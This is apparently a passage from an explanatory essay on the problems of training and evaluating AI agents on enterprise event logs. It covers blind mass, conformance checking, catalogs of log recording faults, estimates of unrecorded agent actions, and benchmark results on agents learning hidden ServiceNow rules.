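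Current language models are similarly better at parts of a task than at whole tasks. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) tests agents on simulated office systems and counts a task as done only if the final database passes every check. In July 2026 the leading model, Claude Fable 5, passed 79% of the checks but completed only 51% of the tasks. IT service management was among the hardest areas, with a success rate of 28%. The test's live leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, now includes versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the top score is still 51.1%.

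### What a match with the log can't prove

Pal and Bhattacharya acknowledge that their test counts a step as "correct" if it matches the recorded step, so their method finds rare cases rather than wrong records. Schedulers for the Phoenix waiting lists entered false dates so routinely that the practice would have had low blind mass and low entropy. If only one clerk paused a payment to phone the supplier, the method would class that decision as unsupported.

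As in T-Tech's tests, an agent also loses marks for a sensible step that differs from the recorded one. But the test is more lenient than deployment in that the agent never had to recover from its own errors. A log doesn't record what would have happened after a different step, so the simulated agent always continued from what people had done.

### Comparing the log with the official procedure

Conformance checking can find some bad practices that are too common for blind mass to detect. An analyst writes the official procedure in a machine-readable form, and software lists the cases that depart from it. One common score is the smallest number of steps the analyst would have to add to or remove from a case to make it match the procedure.

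For some items in the purchasing log, van Dongen describes a rule, much like the one Suchman's clerks followed on paper, that the values of the order, the goods receipt and the invoice should match. If staff paid a fifth of these invoices before any goods arrived, an agent would have tens of thousands of examples to copy and blind mass would be low, but a conformance check would flag every one of those payments. Gutermuth, Lahann and colleagues (2019) examined this log for compliance in *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling*, partly through manual analysis.

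Someone still has to work out what a deviation from procedure means. *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (2025) points out that real deviations look much like recording errors in a log. If a case has no goods receipt, the goods may never have arrived, or a warehouse worker may have unloaded them and forgotten to record the delivery. A developer who deletes all such cases would remove some sound decisions and examples of staff coping well when the procedure didn't fit.

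The opposite error is harder to catch, because fabricated paperwork that follows the procedure can pass the check as easily as the files Suchman's clerks completed afterward.

People who review an agent's steps face a similar limit. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a diagram of the agent's work helped reviewers notice a missing branch or a step that had not used its input. It helped little when the error was a fictional place in a CV. Even with the diagram, reviewers reached the wrong judgment in 8 of 23 sessions.

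### Catalogs of recording faults

Process-mining researchers have also cataloged the faults in event logs, usually sorting them into missing, incorrect, imprecise and irrelevant data. The best-known catalog, *Event Log Imperfection Patterns* (Suriadi, Andrews and colleagues, 2017), warns that analysis software will produce a result from any log it can read, however bad the data. Imitation learning will likewise produce a model from any readable log, even if the data are bad.

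The catalog has 11 patterns, and *Towards a Taxonomy of Software Log Smells* (2024) notes that each comes with advice on detecting and repairing it. In one pattern, a person fills in a form and the software gives every entry the time the form was saved. A nurse who took a patient's temperature at 9:00 and gave a drug at 9:40 may appear to have done both at 10:15. The sign of this pattern is a group of events with exactly the same time. In another pattern, two departments use different names for one activity, so a count of pairs treats it as two rarer activities and overstates blind mass.

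*Enhancing Event Log Quality*, by Fischer, Goel and colleagues, concentrates on faulty timestamps because they can put steps in the wrong order. This is a serious problem for an agent that learns to predict the next step. If clerks enter deliveries in a batch at the end of the day, the agent may learn to pay for goods before checking that they have arrived.

When one invoice covers five items, a log organized by item can repeat it in five cases, so a single decision looks like five. Newer, object-centric logs avoid this by linking each event to every order, item and invoice it concerns. These links can also be wrong, so object-centric logs need different checks. *Object-centric event-data imperfection patterns* (Sadeghianasl, Wynn and colleagues, 2026) catalogs data problems in such logs.

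The table applies the three methods to some invented problems in a purchasing log.

| Problem | Blind mass | Conformance check | Search for recording faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type of purchase came up only 12 times | Finds it | Finds it only if staff broke the procedure | Misses it |
| Staff routinely pay before goods arrive | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| A clerk enters the whole day's deliveries at 5 p.m. | Misses it | May find steps out of order | Finds it |
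| A clerk records a delivery that never came, and the values match | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

To catch the false delivery, the company would need evidence from outside the log, such as a stock count.

A second log can sometimes show how many events are missing from the first. Suppose a phone system recorded 400 calls to suppliers, clerks' notes mention 300, and 240 appear in both. The notes cover 60% of the calls the phone system recorded. If they also cover 60% of all calls, there were 500, and 40 of them appear in neither log. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies this method to AI agents' own logs and lists six conditions it requires. When records had exact IDs, the estimated range contained the true number about 95% of the time. When some kinds of action were more likely than others to go unrecorded, the range contained the true number only 19%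 of the time, and nothing in the result revealed the problem. Office logs would often have this problem, since people have more reason to leave out an awkward call than a routine one.

### Hidden rules in a simulated IT department

Even an accurate list of steps may omit what those steps caused. Assigning a laptop could be one of the most common actions in an IT department's log, with almost no blind mass, and still trigger an automatic rule that changes something else. World of Workflows, the ServiceNow test environment by Gupta and colleagues, has more than 4,000 such rules and 55 longer automated workflows, which the agents can't see.

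Its main example is an employee whose security clearance drops when an agent assigns them the first of two pieces of equipment. Suppose the clearance falls from level 3 to level 2 and the second piece requires level 3. The agent assigns the second piece and receives another success message, although the employee is no longer allowed to have it.

An audit trail would have shown the clearance drop from 3 to 2 before the second assignment. Gupta and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on 50 tasks, and all four did better when they could read audit trail entries during the tasks. None of the models was trained on the entries.

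| Model | Tasks completed, without → with audit entries | Completed without breaking a rule, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% → 32% | 2% → 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% → 42% | 6% → 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% → 58% | 4% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% → 36% | 8% → 14% |

The paper's claim that audit entries raised task success by up to seven times holds only for tasks completed without breaking a rule, where GPT-5.1 went from one task to seven. When tasks that broke a rule are also counted, success didn't double for any model. The tasks were variations on ten templates that the researchers designed to trigger hidden workflows, so the benefit in ordinary office work would probably be smaller.

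Even with the entries, the best model broke a rule or failed in 70% of tasks. The models failed to track users and equipment as changes piled up, and none identified the tasks that the rules made impossible. The entries also raised the cost of a task from $1.79 to $3.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many companies would hesitate to give an agent this much access to their databases.

### Learning the rules from old audit trails

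An agent might not need live audit entries if it could learn the hidden rules from old ones. Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, using 27,243 recorded actions from 64 simulated companies. They trained models to predict which database fields an action would change, then scored the overlap between predicted and actual changes. If an action changes ten fields and the model predicts eight changes, six of them correctly, there are 12 distinct changes across the two sets and six appear in both, so the score is 50%.

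A trained version of Google's open model Gemma 4 scored 91.6% on systems like those in its training data. It scored 41% on newly invented systems, although the researchers had given it the relevant rules to read. The untrained version scored 38% on the new systems, so little of what the model learned in training carried over. One of the other two models did gain about ten points from training.

Without the rules, every model did badly on the new systems. GPT-5 scored 10% when it had to guess, 32% when it could look up the rules in the live system, and 42% when the researchers supplied the right ones. Looking up the rules also helped newer models on the prediction tasks from World of Workflows. For single actions, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 40% to 45% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 32% to 44%.

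This matters to anyone who buys another company's records. Spirit's ServiceNow tickets reflect the rules Spirit had set up, and an agent trained on them could expect the same side effects at an airline with different rules. The tickets would still be useful for learning how people describe a broken printer, but the agent would do better to learn the effects of its actions from the current rules, if the company lets it read them.

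Rules also change within a single company. Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, had agents work out the rules of a small ServiceNow system by experiment. The researchers couldn't use the audit log alone to score the results, because it showed that a field had changed but not which rule had changed it, and it had no entries for the creation of new records.

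The researchers then changed one rule, added another and removed a third without telling the agents. All three models they tested noticed the changed rule and the new one, but none dropped the removed rule, which had calculated a line's total from its quantity and price. Each model kept that rule even after editing those fields at least once, seeing that no total appeared, and reading a list of active rules that no longer included it. A new or different value needs an explanation, and the agents' instructions asked for one, but nothing prompted the agents to check whether an expected change had failed to happen.

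An old log could mislead an agent in the same way, with thousands of entries that support the retired rule and none that show it ended. In the experiment, agents that started from scratch after the removal predicted changes 3 to 10 points better than those that kept their earlier notes. But the agents that started from scratch did worse after the other two changes, so discarding everything whenever a rule changes would be wasteful. A company could instead keep a dated list of retired rules with the log and have the developer drop or mark the entries that depend on them.
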